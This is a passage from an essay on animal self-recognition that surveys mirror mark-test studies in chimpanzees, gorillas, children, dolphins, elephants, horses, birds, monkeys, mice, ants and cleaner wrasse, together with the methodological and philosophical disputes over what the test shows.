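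The missing test, in which either the animal's weight or a box holds down the mat, would separate these possibilities. An animal that moved the right obstacle at once would be attributing the same property, holding down the mat, to itself and to another object, as Evans's stricter form of the test requires. Peacocke would find this significant, since one of his forms of self-consciousness consists in applying to oneself a concept that one does not understand through one's own case. Musholt might not, because she says that people do not experience their bodies as objects among others, and that a self becomes explicit by contrast with other subjects, not with inanimate things. But perspective alone does not explain how an animal could treat its body as one heavy thing among several. In the terms used here, such behavior would be strong evidence of an explicit self-representation, and it need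 not involve awareness of other minds.

### Where the disagreement is about words

Whichever side is right, animals act on information about their bodies and positions, and in ants and flies this information can be wrong in ways that researchers can predict. Either way, none of the four cases shows an animal thinking about itself as itself. Neither Bermúdez nor Peacocke infers that any of them does, because both treat conceptual "I"-thoughts as a further step.

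Much of the remaining disagreement is verbal. Musholt reserves "self-consciousness" for the ability to think "I"-thoughts, and in *Self-consciousness and nonconceptual content* (2011) she argues that states without concepts provide at best implicit self-related information. But according to a review of her book *Thinking about Oneself*, she allows that experiences with such information could be called primitive self-consciousness. The reviewer points out that her conclusion would then have to change, because only a sophisticated form of self-consciousness would depend on other minds. In the discussion of *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, the philosopher Rocco Gennaro suggested that he and Musholt might partly be defining the term differently, and she agreed. Whether to call an ant's record of its position a representation of itself is also largely a verbal question, since Bermúdez and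 Musholt could predict the same mistakes by the ant.

Musholt expects awareness of oneself and awareness of others to develop together. In her account, infants do not distinguish self from other at birth, begin to do so implicitly at nine to twelve months and explicitly at fourteen to eighteen months, and have concepts of both from about four years. The reviewer objects that Musholt herself acknowledges evidence that newborns can already tell their own bodies from other things. It would also count against her view if an animal species could apply the same fact to itself or to something else, as in the test with the box, but showed no sign of tracking what others see or feel.

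The ant, the bee and the cricket never have to consider whom their information is about, because the information they use in these tasks could only be about themselves. An animal in front of a mirror is more like a Z-lander who has just received a telephone call from abroad. The body it sees might belong to another animal, so it has to consider whose body it is.

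## The mirror test in apes and children

A chimpanzee that picks its teeth in front of a mirror seems to recognize itself, but an observer could mistake ordinary grooming for self-recognition. The American psychologist Gordon Gallup had watched chimpanzees do such things and was convinced that they recognized themselves. According to Nautilus' *What do animals see in a mirror*, he doubted that his descriptions would convince anyone else, so he devised the mark test, which gives numerical results.

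### Gallup's experiment

According to *Simian Selves*, Gallup used four wild-born chimpanzees at the Delta Regional Primate Research Center. He kept each one alone in a small cage in an otherwise empty room, facing a full-length mirror for eight hours a day. After ten days, each had spent about 80 hours with its reflection.

Gallup reports in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977) that the chimpanzees' social displays began to give way to self-directed behaviour, such as grooming, after the second or third day. From then on, the chimpanzees also spent less time looking at the mirror.

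After the tenth day Gallup anaesthetised each chimpanzee and took the mirror away. He painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear with a bright red dye, which he had tested on his own skin to make sure it had no smell and could not be felt. Once the chimpanzee was awake, observers counted how often it touched the marked skin, first without the mirror and then after Gallup put it back.

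The number of touches rose more than 25-fold with the mirror. The chimpanzees reached for the marked eyebrow over twice as often as for the marked ear, and they looked at the mirror longer than they had in the preceding days. Some inspected or sniffed the fingers that had touched the dye, although it had long since dried. Gallup published only group totals, so readers could not tell how much each animal contributed. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes later complained about this in *Self-recognition in primates* (1995).

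Gallup also tested rhesus, stumptail and crab-eating macaques. After up to three weeks with a mirror, none used it to examine itself or reached for the marks. He later gave one crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror, and it failed too.

Researchers often describe a stage called contingency testing between the social and self-directed stages. The animal makes unusual movements in front of the mirror, apparently to see whether the image follows. The stages can overlap. *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror* describes contingent and self-directed behaviour increasing in parallel as social responses decline. Contingency testing is the hardest stage to interpret. Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022), in *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, point out that the animal may be trying to get what it takes for a stranger to stop copying it and respond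 normally.

### What the controls rule out

An animal may touch its brow because the dye itches or because it often touches its brow anyway. Researchers measure how often such touches occur during a period without a mirror. Most other controls address explanations that this baseline does not rule out.

The anaesthetic keeps the animal from noticing the marking. Researchers who avoid anaesthetics can use sham marking instead, touching the animal in the same place and way on several occasions, usually without leaving any colour. An animal that responds to the touch alone should respond after the sham marks too. Koko, a gorilla trained in sign language, almost never touched the target area of her head in sham sessions. When she had a real mark and could see herself in a mirror, she touched it almost 50 times.

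Seeing a mirror could excite a chimpanzee and make it touch its face more. Gallup therefore anaesthetised and marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. These chimpanzees treated the reflection as another chimpanzee and never reached for the marks. This makes excitement an unlikely explanation and suggests that the first group had learned something about the mirror during the ten days.

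An animal that ignores a mark on its brow may not care about marks. To test for this, researchers put a second mark on the wrist or belly, where the animal can see it without a mirror. An animal that investigates this mark but ignores the one on its brow is evidently interested in marks, but has not used the mirror to find the one on its face.

The animal should also not have been trained to touch marks. Gallup and colleagues compare such training to teaching people the answers to an IQ test, because the score rises but no longer measures intelligence. They add that a trained animal that recognises itself should use the mirror for other purposes too, such as grooming.

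### The dispute over anaesthesia

Heyes argued that the anaesthetic could explain Gallup's result. Researchers tested the chimpanzees a few hours after the injection, always first without the mirror and then with it. Chimpanzees that were still drowsy would have moved little in the first test. By the time the researchers returned the mirror, the drug would have worn off further, so the chimpanzees would have touched their faces, including the marks, more often even if they had learned nothing from their reflections.

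Her hypothesis also explained why monkeys fail. In one study chimpanzees touched their faces about 6.1 times in five minutes and monkeys 0.3 times, so a monkey recovering from an anaesthetic would seldom touch a mark by chance. The difference between species is uncertain, however, because another study recorded 4.2 touches in monkeys, and researchers observed the species in different conditions.

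Heyes also questioned whether the effect was as large as Gallup's totals implied. She collected counts from later experiments by Calhoun and Thompson, by Swartz and Evans, and by a group led by Daniel Povinelli. Each period, with or without the mirror, lasted 30 minutes.

| Experiment | Chimpanzees | Mean touches without mirror | Mean touches with mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and Thompson, 1988 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
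| Swartz and Evans, 1991 | 11 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Povinelli's group, 1993 | 30 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Individual chimpanzees differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the 1993 experiment, the standard deviation with the mirror was 8.0, about twice the mean. Since counts can't be negative, a few chimpanzees must have touched their marks very often and most rarely. Only one of Swartz and Evans's 11 chimpanzees touched its marks more with the mirror than without. These figures fit the view that some chimpanzees recognise themselves and others don't, but they also show that a group average can prove little.

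In *Further Reflections on Self-Recognition in Primates* (1995), Gallup and five co-authors replied that most touches came soon after the mirror returned, whereas a drug wearing off should produce a gradual rise. Heyes answered that nobody had published figures on the timing, and that excitement at seeing the mirror could also cause an early burst of touching. To settle the matter, she proposed filming each chimpanzee alone and counting touches to the marked and unmarked brow and ear, with and without the mirror. Recovery or excitement should increase touching on both sides of the face. Only an animal that sees the marks in the mirror should favour the marked side, and only while the mirror is there.

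Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues (1997) made this comparison in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*. Chimpanzees that recognised themselves touched the marked brow and ear almost exclusively, and only when they could see themselves. Their interest was strongest right after the mirror appeared and soon faded. This is the pattern Heyes had asked for, and her hypothesis does not predict it. Itchy dye would not explain it either, because the dye should also itch without a mirror.

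Later work did not use anaesthetic. In *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image* (2017), researchers openly put stickers on chimpanzees that were awake and showed them pictures of themselves on a monitor. Three chimpanzees removed the stickers. They directed more behaviour at their own bodies when the picture was live or one to four seconds late than in four comparison conditions. If they had found the stickers by feel alone, their behaviour should not have depended on how up to date the picture was.

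The evidence that some chimpanzees use a mirror to inspect their own bodies is therefore strong. Heyes also argued that this ability, even if researchers demonstrated it, would not imply a self-concept, and the 1997 experiment did not test that claim.

### How many apes pass

Even among chimpanzees, many fail the mirror test. Anderson and Gallup, in *Mirror self-recognition* (2015), review the largest study comparing chimpanzees of different ages, in which Povinelli's group gave mirrors to 92 captive animals. Only one of the 46 aged two to six showed self-recognition, by exploring its body in the mirror or passing the mark test. Self-recognition was most common between ages eight and 15, and older adults showed fewer signs of it.

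Smaller studies put the first signs much earlier, at around two and a half years. *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* (Bard, Todd and colleagues, 2006) dates chimpanzees' first mark touches to 28 months. The estimate falls to 24 months if any self-touch that the mirror seems to guide counts as recognition.

Heyes reanalysed the mark tests that Povinelli's group had given to 38 of its chimpanzees and found no reliable link between the results and age. Self-directed behaviour at the mirror did change with age, increasing in young animals and declining in older ones. She asked whether it was plausible that chimpanzees acquire a self-concept as they grow up and then promptly lose it. A simpler possibility is that older chimpanzees lose interest in mirrors, which Anderson and Gallup also report, in which case the decline would not be a measure of self-awareness.

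An individual's result is fairly stable over time. When researchers retested 12 chimpanzees after eight years, 67 per cent reacted as they had the first time. The other third reacted differently, which is a large share if a single test is supposed to show whether an animal has a capacity.

Upbringing also affects self-recognition. In 1971 Gallup and his co-workers compared wild-born chimpanzees with others that had grown up in isolation. The wild-born animals touched their marks 13.5 times as often as the isolated ones, which touched theirs no more than the wild-born group had without a mirror. The isolated chimpanzees kept staring at the mirror throughout, so boredom cannot explain the difference. The researchers then took three more isolated chimpanzees and housed two of them together for three months. Those two showed the first signs of self-recognition, but the third, which stayed alone,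 did not.

Gallup took this as support for the theory that we acquire a concept of ourselves by seeing ourselves as others see us. He acknowledged that isolation might instead impair learning, or that a chimpanzee that has never met another might not notice that the one in the mirror behaves oddly. The experiments included too few animals to distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers have tested far fewer of the other great apes. In 1973 Jürgen Lethmate and Gerti Dücker found that two zoo orangutans used a mirror much as six chimpanzees did, to explore their bodies and investigate marks. Heyes objected that these animals might have felt the marks. *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* (1981) then reported self-recognition in an orangutan under the stricter procedure with a wrist mark. Bonobos pick at their noses and eyes in front of a mirror, but the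 studies that showed this did not include a mark test.

### Gorillas and eye contact

Gorillas are the exception among great apes, although they are at least as closely related to humans as orangutans are. In the 1981 experiment, Suarez and Gallup gave four gorillas 80 hours with a mirror, as long as Gallup's first chimpanzees had. The gorillas were very interested in the marks on their wrists but ignored the ones on their brows.

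Later results conflict. Murray and colleagues scored 21 published studies, 15 of which included a mark test, and eight of those reported that a gorilla touched its mark. But five of the eight tested a single gorilla, and in two of these five the researchers had first trained the animal to use a mirror or remove stickers. Studies improved over the years, but the quality of their methods did not correlate significantly with the strength of their evidence (−0.13). Anderson and Gallup, who wrote the review with Murray, have long argued that the capacity is limited, but anyone can check the review's scoring.

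Gorillas avoid staring at one another, so some may fail the mirror test because they look away and never learn that the reflection is their own. In 1999 Daniel Shillito, Gallup and Benjamin Beck tested this explanation with two mirrors set at an angle, which let a gorilla see itself without making eye contact. Two gorillas had about 45 minutes a day with the mirrors for 33 days. Both investigated marks on their wrists, but neither touched the mark on its head or used the mirrors to explore its body. The results were the same with ordinary mirrors and no humans present.

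The result counts against gaze avoidance as the whole explanation, but it concerns only two gorillas, and one of them, a male named Mopie, later did better. After other researchers trained him to exchange stickers for food, he looked in a mirror and removed a sticker from his head. He also touched a laser spot below his chin that he could see only in the mirror, but he did not respond to one on his head. The training may have given him a reason to look for marks, or it may have taught him a response he would never have produced otherwise.

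Utrecht University's *Gorillas match chimpanzees in self-awareness study* (2025) describes a test that needs no mirror. Apes had to open the lid of a box to get food. In some trials the box stood on a pole, so the ape had to sit on the lid it was trying to lift. Gorillas and chimpanzees moved off the lid equally quickly. Jorg Massen, the biologist who led the study, thinks gorillas may fail mirror tests because they dislike looking at faces. The box task shows that gorillas can recognize that their own weight is holding the lid down, or at least learn to move when a lid sticks, but it does not show why they ignore a mark on their brow in mirror tests.

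Gallup has proposed that the ancestors of gorillas could recognise themselves and that gorillas lost the ability. Povinelli suggested that growing up among humans might restore it, which would fit the success of gorillas such as Koko on the mirror test. Both ideas are hard to test because there are so few well-documented cases.

### Children in different cultures

The American psychologist Beulah Amsterdam devised a similar test for infants independently of Gallup and published it in 1972. She put rouge on each child's nose while the child was awake, then watched the child at a mirror. Towards the end of their first year, children mostly smile and babble at their reflection. In the second year, some become coy or avoid it. A few touch the rouge at around 18 months, and most do by age two.

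These ages come mainly from Western children. Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues (2011), in *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition*, gave a simplified version of the test to 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years. Very few touched the mark, though healthy six-year-olds almost certainly know who they are. Broesch and colleagues suggest that Western parents encourage independence, so their children feel free to explore the mark. Children who learn to comply with adults may assume that an adult put the mark there on purpose and leave it alone.

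Familiarity with mirrors and the ages that researchers choose also affect the result. Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues, in *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers* (2026), tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a farming community in Vanuatu. Only 29 per cent passed, and the youngest of them was 24 months old. But the pass rate rose with age, and most children passed by the end of their third year. If the researchers had tested only children up to 24 months old, almost none would have passed. Children who did well also tended to show embarrassment and to groom themselves at the mirror, which supports the view that the test measures self-recognition in this community too.

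### Why a failure proves little

To pass, a child or an ape has to look at the reflection, recognise it as its own, notice the mark, think it worth investigating and be willing to touch it. Failure at any step looks the same to an observer. A failure is stronger evidence against self-recognition if individuals that do recognise themselves usually pass.

Let *t* be the chance that an individual passes if it recognises itself, and *f* the chance that it passes by accident if it does not. A failure multiplies the odds that the individual recognises itself by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). Suppose *f* is 0.05. If *t* is 0.9, a failure multiplies the odds by about 0.11, which is strong evidence against self-recognition. If *t* is 0.1, it multiplies them by about 0.95, which is almost no evidence.

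In Kenya *t* was evidently very low, since most of the older children must have recognised themselves. Nobody knows its value for apes. A wrist mark helps because researchers can use it to check whether the animal is willing to touch marks at all, so the failure of Suarez and Gallup's gorillas is better evidence than a failure without this control. But the wrist mark doesn't show whether a gorilla looked at its own face for long enough to recognise it.

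The mirror test is also hard to apply to species that cannot touch their faces. In 1977 Gallup thought porpoises might be able to recognise themselves, because their brains are unusually large and complex, but he did not know how to test an animal with flippers instead of arms and fingers.

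## Mirror tests in other mammals, birds and invertebrates

Most species clearly fail the mark test, including pigs, dogs, cats, pandas and parrots. Researchers have claimed that dolphins, elephants, horses, magpies and a species of crow pass it. But only the evidence for chimpanzees and, to a lesser degree, orangutans is generally accepted, according to *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*. The disputed claims rest on small experiments, and the few attempts to repeat them have mostly failed to reproduce the results.

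### Dolphins

A dolphin cannot touch a mark on its head, but it can turn the marked part of its body towards a mirror. In 2001 the researchers Diana Reiss and Lori Marino relied on this behaviour to test two captive bottlenose dolphins. They inked marks on places the dolphins could not see directly, and sometimes applied a sham mark that left no ink. Science News' *Dolphins may seek selves in mirror images* reports that the dolphins ignored sham marks before the trials with real ink. With visible marks, they approached the mirror sooner, circled their heads and viewed the marked area closely.

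Critics objected that observers had to judge which movements were self-inspection. A dolphin twisting in front of a mirror might be displaying to what it takes for a stranger, and one that hurries to the mirror after being handled might be seeking company. Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, therefore measured only which eye a dolphin turned to the mirror, and for how long. They put dye around both eyes of four dolphins, using transparent dye on both sides in some sessions and yellow dye around one eye in others.

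Three of the four dolphins spent more time at the mirror when they had a yellow mark. The three males usually swam anticlockwise, which turned their right eyes to the mirror, but this preference reversed when the left eye was yellow. When the right eye was yellow, the dolphins showed it more than before, but the increase was not significant. The fourth dolphin, Darwin, ignored the mirror. He hung just below the surface and turned his marked eye upwards, which he never did in sessions without a mark. It is unclear what he could see there, because a calm surface viewed from directly below mostly shows what is above the water, not a reflection.

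A dolphin might also behave like this without recognising itself. If it took the reflection for a stranger with an interesting yellow mark at its eye, it would have to keep its own marked eye towards the mirror to keep seeing the mark. Loth and colleagues tested whether dolphins find such marks interesting on others by letting two dolphins watch each other through a net. Neither looked longer at the other when it had a yellow mark than when it had transparent dye. This is a good control, though it involved only two animals.

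Rachel Morrison and Reiss studied two young dolphins for three years and saw one of them, at seven months old, direct behaviour at itself in front of a mirror, according to Hunter College's *new study finds dolphins demonstrate self awareness earlier than humans and chimpanzees*. That finding depends on the kind of judgement that critics questioned in 2001. Only one study has found similar results in killer whales.

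### Elephants and horses

Elephants can reach most of their bodies with their trunks, so they can take the standard test. Two Asian elephants failed an early version that used a fairly small mirror placed out of their reach. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, gave three females at the Bronx Zoo a mirror almost 2.5 metres square that they could touch. None treated the reflection as another elephant. Two tried to look over and behind the mirror, and all three brought food to it and ate there. One, Maxine, used her trunk to pull her ear slowly towards the glass.

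The researchers then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross on the other. One elephant, Happy, walked to the mirror, left, and returned seven minutes later. After leaving again, she repeatedly touched the white cross, then went back and touched it in front of the mirror. During her visits and the 90 seconds after them, she touched the visibly marked side of her head 12 times and never touched the other side.

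If the touches were independent and equally likely to land on either side, the probability of 12 out of 12 would be about 1 in 4,000. They were not independent, because an elephant that has just touched one spot is likely to touch it again. The other two elephants touched neither mark. Happy did not touch hers on two later marking days, and none of the three responded when the researchers marked them again two months later.

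Plotnik and colleagues argue that Happy may have lost interest, as chimpanzees do once they find that a mark is harmless. That is possible, but the claim still rests on one morning with one elephant. The researchers also did not test Happy with a visible mark and a covered mirror, which would have shown whether she could smell or feel the white pigment. They left out this test because the zoo could not separate the elephants from their companions, and they feared that a companion would draw attention to the mark. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, a 2023 review, calls the evidence for the species very uncertain.

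Mirror tests in horses measure how long the animals rub or scratch their faces. *Are horses capable of mirror self-recognition?* (Baragli, Demuru and colleagues, 2017) reported a pilot study with four horses. The same group then tested 14 more in *If horses had toes* (Baragli, Scopa and colleagues, 2021), but excluded three because they reacted to the mirror with fear or aggression. The other 11 spent half an hour at the mirror with a cross of transparent gel on each cheek and, the next day, half an hour with crosses of coloured gel.

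The horses scratched their faces for an average of 6.2 seconds when the marks were coloured and 1.3 seconds when they were transparent. The time they spent scratching the rest of their bodies did not differ significantly (5.4 seconds against 8.6), so they were not just itchier all over. Nine of the 11 horses scratched their faces when the marks were coloured, and five did when they were transparent.

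This is the largest of these positive results, but its design has two weaknesses. The horses always received the coloured marks a day after the transparent ones, so their cheeks had already been exposed to gel once. And no horse wore coloured marks while the mirror was covered, so the experiment cannot rule out that horses felt or smelled the added pigment. Six seconds of scratching in half an hour is also a small effect that slight irritation could produce.

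### Magpies and crows

The magpie experiment included the control that the elephant and horse studies lacked. In *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008) stuck a small paper disc to the throats of five hand-raised magpies, where the birds could not see it directly. The disc was either coloured (yellow or red) or black like the surrounding feathers. The birds faced a mirror in half of the sessions and a grey plate of the same size in the other half. Each bird had two 20-minute sessions in each of the four conditions.

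Prior and colleagues gave five magpies a mirror test with a disc stuck to their feathers. Two of the birds, Gerti and Goldie, directed significantly more of their scratching and preening at the disc when it was coloured and a mirror was present. Gerti tried to reach it with her beak, failed, and scraped it off with her foot. Both birds stopped reaching for the spot once the disc was gone. A third magpie, Schatzi, tried to reach the disc twice, and the other two mostly attacked the mirror or jumped about in the cage. The researchers did not claim that magpies have the self-consciousness typical of humans, and they warned that five birds are too few to show how common mirror self-recognition is in the species.

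In 2020 Manuel Soler and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight magpies and a very similar procedure. Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar (2021), in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, report that none passed. The birds were more interested in the mirror than in the plate, but they moved towards the mark mostly when they were in front of the plate, where they could not see it. Soler's group suggested that magpies may feel the sticker, or that the two earlier birds had touched theirs by chance.

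Soler's earlier work is consistent with the idea that birds feel the stickers. Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014), in *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, tried the magpie design on jackdaws, which reached for the stickers whether or not they had a mirror. But touch does not explain the 2008 result, because those magpies almost never reached for a coloured disc when they had no mirror.

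Goldie's result is more likely than Gerti's to be due to chance. It met the usual 5 per cent threshold, but if none of five birds recognises itself, the probability that at least one meets that threshold by luck is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Gerti's result was ten times less likely to arise by chance, and she showed the same pattern in later sessions. But the calculation treats each peck or scratch as independent, and preening comes in bouts, as an elephant's touches do. Gerti may have recognised herself, but one bird is too few to draw a conclusion about the species.

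In 2019 Buniyaadi and colleagues reported that four of six Indian house crows passed the mirror test. Parishar and colleagues point out that two of the four had reached for the mark only once or twice, and that one of the other two had preened itself 82 times at the mirror before it was marked. They tested five crows, giving them more time at the mirror and using larger, heavier stickers. The crows immediately pulled off stickers they could see on their wings and bellies, so they were willing to remove them. None reached for the stickers on its head or throat while facing the mirror.

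| Species | Study | Animals tested | Result with a visible mark | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottlenose dolphin | Reiss and Marino, 2001 | 2 | Both viewed the marked areas in the mirror | Loth and colleagues: 3 of 4 spent longer at the mirror |
| Asian elephant | Plotnik and colleagues | 3 | 1 touched the mark, on one day | Same elephants, marked again later: none touched it |
| Horse | Baragli and colleagues | 14, of which 11 analysed | Scratched the face for 6.2 seconds, against 1.3 with a sham mark | Follows the same group's pilot with 4 horses |
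| Magpie | Prior and colleagues | 5 | 2 reached for the mark more often | Soler's group, 2020: none of 8 passed |
| Indian house crow | Buniyaadi and colleagues, 2019 | 6 | 4 reported to pass, 2 of them clearly | Parishar and colleagues: none of 5 passed |

Small birds are also hard to test because they preen so often that some preening will land on the mark. Parishar and colleagues also tested six male zebra finches, and two preened their throats more at the mirror when they had a red spot there. But both did the same with a black spot on black feathers, and neither responded to a red spot on the head. Parishar and colleagues did not count this as a pass. Kraft, Forštová and colleagues (2017) found no sign of self-recognition in great tits, another small songbird, in *No evidence for self-recognition in a small passerine, the great tit*.

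Some birds can use a mirror without showing any sign of recognising themselves. New Caledonian crows and grey parrots found hidden food with a mirror but did not use one to inspect their bodies. A bird can find the food by learning that reflections correspond to things elsewhere, without learning that one of the reflections is its own.

### Monkeys that learn to use a mirror

Monkeys almost always fail the standard test, but two kinds of experiment have given different results. In the first, a surgical implant served as the mark. Rajala and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, studied rhesus macaques that wore head implants for brain recordings. In front of a mirror, the monkeys inspected the implant and their genitals, which they could not otherwise see, and they did not do this without the mirror. Rajala and colleagues suggest that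 an implant is conspicuous enough to overcome a monkey's reluctance to look its reflection in the face.

Some researchers call this a felt mark test. A monkey can feel an implant, unlike Gallup's dye, and can reach for it in the dark. When it touches the implant in front of a mirror, it feels its fingers there while seeing a hand on an implant. That may teach it to connect the image with its own body, but being able to feel the implant makes the test easier, because the monkey does not have to find the mark by sight.

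In the second kind of experiment, researchers deliberately provide the connection. In 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues sat rhesus macaques in front of a mirror and shone a visible, irritating laser on their faces. The monkeys learned to touch the spot. After two to five weeks they also touched spots of harmless light and odourless dye, which they could locate only by looking. In their home cages, five of the seven trained monkeys touched marks on their faces or ears and then looked at or sniffed their fingers. They also used the mirror to explore parts of the body they could not normally see. Four untrained monkeys that had spent time with a mirror did none of this.

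*Do animals have awareness of self?* quotes Gallup's objection that an animal can act as if it recognises itself without actually doing so. The strength of this objection depends on how far the learned behaviour generalises. In 1981 a group that included the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons over a long period to peck at spots they could see only in a mirror. The pigeons made no other use of the mirror, and a later attempt to repeat the result failed. Most of Chang's monkeys learned something more general than a response to a spot. They also used the mirror to explore their bodies, which met Gallup's own standard for trained animals.

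An irritating laser is not essential for teaching a macaque to find marks on its body in a mirror. *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* (2021) describes a Japanese macaque whose trainer touched her and moved her limbs while she watched in a full-length mirror. She later touched her body where a laser pointer shone, in places visible only in the mirror, although the researchers never rewarded her for touching herself. They then recorded from an area of her brain that processes touch and found neurons that also responded to what she saw in the mirror. Because they studied only one monkey, the recordings are better evidence of what training can do than of what macaques do in general.

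These experiments suggest that macaques lack a link between the body they see and the body they feel, but are able to form one. They also make it harder to defend a simple division between species that pass and species that fail. Capuchin and spider monkeys fail the mark test, but they do not treat their reflection as they would a stranger.

### Mice and the hippocampus

In 2024 Jun Yokose, William Marks and Takashi Kitamura reported a similar dependence on touch in mice. They put ink on the heads of black mice and measured how much the mice groomed their heads in front of a mirror. A large white patch increased the grooming. A small white patch did not, and neither did black ink, which was invisible against the fur. So the mice groomed more only when they could both see the mark and feel the ink.

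The effect also depended on the animals' past. The mice had to be used to the mirror, and the effect did not appear in mice that had lived alone or in black mice that had grown up among white ones. Gallup's isolated chimpanzees also failed, but he could not tell whether isolation had simply impaired their learning. The black mice help address this question because they had company but had never seen a mouse that looked like them.

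Yokose and colleagues then found a group of neurons that became active when a mouse faced the mirror and again when it returned to it. These neurons are in the ventral hippocampus, the lower part of a structure known mainly for memory and navigation. When the researchers silenced the neurons, the mice groomed the marked area less. The neurons also responded to another mouse of the same strain.

The last result makes the cells hard to interpret. They may encode the mouse's own appearance, learned partly by seeing its companions, as Yokose and colleagues propose. Or they may encode what a familiar black mouse looks like, and respond to the reflection because it matches. Either would explain why mice need company of their own colour. The group described the behaviour as resembling self-recognition and did not claim that mice are self-aware.

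### Ants and crabs

In 2015, Marie-Claire Cammaerts and Roger Cammaerts reported that ants of three *Myrmica* species tried to clean themselves when they had a blue dot on the front of the head and faced a mirror. They did not try when the dot was brown, which matched their bodies, or when they had a blue dot but no mirror.

These are nominally much the same controls as in the magpie experiment. But a *Myrmica* worker has only one or two hundred facets in each eye, compared with several thousand in a honeybee, so its view of a tiny dot on an ant's face must be extremely coarse. Ants also clean their heads and antennae constantly. A convincing repeat would need a second laboratory and observers who count the cleaning without knowing whether the ant faces a mirror or a blank surface. No such repeat appears to exist.

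A 2023 study of Atlantic ghost crabs concluded that they have a rudimentary form of self-awareness. It too seems to be the only study of its kind. An animal may calm down in front of a mirror because it has grown used to a stranger that never attacks, and Parishar and colleagues explain the fading responses of some of their crows this way. In both crabs and crows, only a response to a mark that the animal can neither feel nor see without the mirror would rule out this explanation.

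### Recognising one's own smell

Dogs fail the mirror test, but they rely heavily on smell. The biologist Marc Bekoff moved patches of urine-stained snow around on walks with his dog, and found that the dog sniffed its own urine less than other dogs' urine, wherever the patch was. Alexandra Horowitz turned this into an experiment, published in 2017, in which dogs sniffed canisters that held their own urine, the urine of other dogs, or their own urine with another smell added as the mark. The dogs spent longer sniffing their own urine when it had the mark.

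A dog might sniff its own altered scent for longer because its own smell has changed, or because it sniffs longer at anything with a new smell in it. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to offer the added smell by itself and mixed with another animal's scent. Freiburger, Miller and Skinner included such comparisons in a 2024 study of snakes. They collected scent by wiping the snakes' skin with cotton pads and used olive oil as the mark. Eastern garter snakes flicked their tongues for longer at their own scent with oil than at oil alone or at another snake's scent with oil. Ball pythons, which are less social, showed no such difference.

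The garter snake result is hard to explain by novelty alone, because the oil was equally new on every pad. It still shows less than passing a mirror test would. A reflection moves with the animal, so the animal can work out whose image it is by comparing what it sees with what it does. A scent on a pad doesn't respond to the snake's movements, so the snake has to compare it with a remembered smell, and its own smell is the one it knows best. The snake could therefore notice that its most familiar smell has changed without connecting that smell to its own body.

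## The cleaner wrasse experiments

Outside chimpanzees, the largest set of positive mirror results comes from the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, a reef fish about as long as a finger. It lives in the tropical Indo-Pacific and eats parasites off larger fish, which biologists call its clients. Its brain is average-sized for its family, and its last common ancestor with mammals lived about 450 million years ago. If this fish recognises itself, self-recognition requires neither a large brain nor a close relationship to humans.

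The wrasse also suits the mark test unusually well. It feeds mainly on gnathiid isopods, crustaceans one or two millimetres long that look like dark dots on a client's skin, so it has good reason to notice a small dark mark. It bites parasites it sees on other fish. Fish cannot touch their own throats, but many scrape themselves on rocks or sand to remove parasites. A wrasse that mistook its reflection for a client should therefore bite the mirror, whereas one that recognised itself should scrape its throat.

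### The first experiment

Masanori Kohda, a biologist in Osaka, first tried the mirror test on a cichlid, a social fish that can tell familiar individuals apart. According to Buehler's *This tiny fish can recognize itself in a mirror* (2019), the cichlid failed, and the team turned to the wrasse.

Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, kept ten wild-caught wrasses in separate tanks, each with a mirror along one wall. Seven attacked their reflections but had stopped by the seventh day. Meanwhile, they began making odd movements in front of the mirror, such as short dashes along the glass and upside-down approaches, about 36 times an hour on the third and fourth days. Wrasses that faced another wrasse through clear glass made no such movements. From the fifth day, the fish spent more time close to the mirror without fighting. The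 researchers compared this sequence to the social behaviour, contingency testing and self-inspection that others had described in chimpanzees.

Paint does not stay on a fish's mucus, so the researchers anaesthetised the wrasses at night and injected a coloured gel just under the skin. The brown mark measured one millimetre by two and resembled a parasite. Four fish received it on the throat, where they could see it only in the mirror. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in total. None did so when they had a mirror but no mark, a mirror and a transparent mark, or a brown mark and a covered mirror. Four other fish had marks on their heads, but wrasses also scrape their faces without any mark, so the researchers counted only throat scraping.

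Four fish is a very small sample, and their earlier behaviour at the mirror did not predict which would pass. The fish that scraped most often, 16 times, was one of three that had hardly fought the reflection or made odd movements in front of it. The fish that never scraped had gone through every stage. If the stages lead up to self-recognition, the fish that went through all of them should have been more likely to scrape.

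The researchers concluded that the wrasses had met the criteria of the mark test but that this did not make them self-aware. They thought that the fish had come to treat the reflection as an image of their own bodies, and that biologists should reconsider what the test measures. Alex Jordan, one of the team, took the same view in the Max Planck Society's *Are fish aware of themselves?*

### A signal to another fish, or an itch

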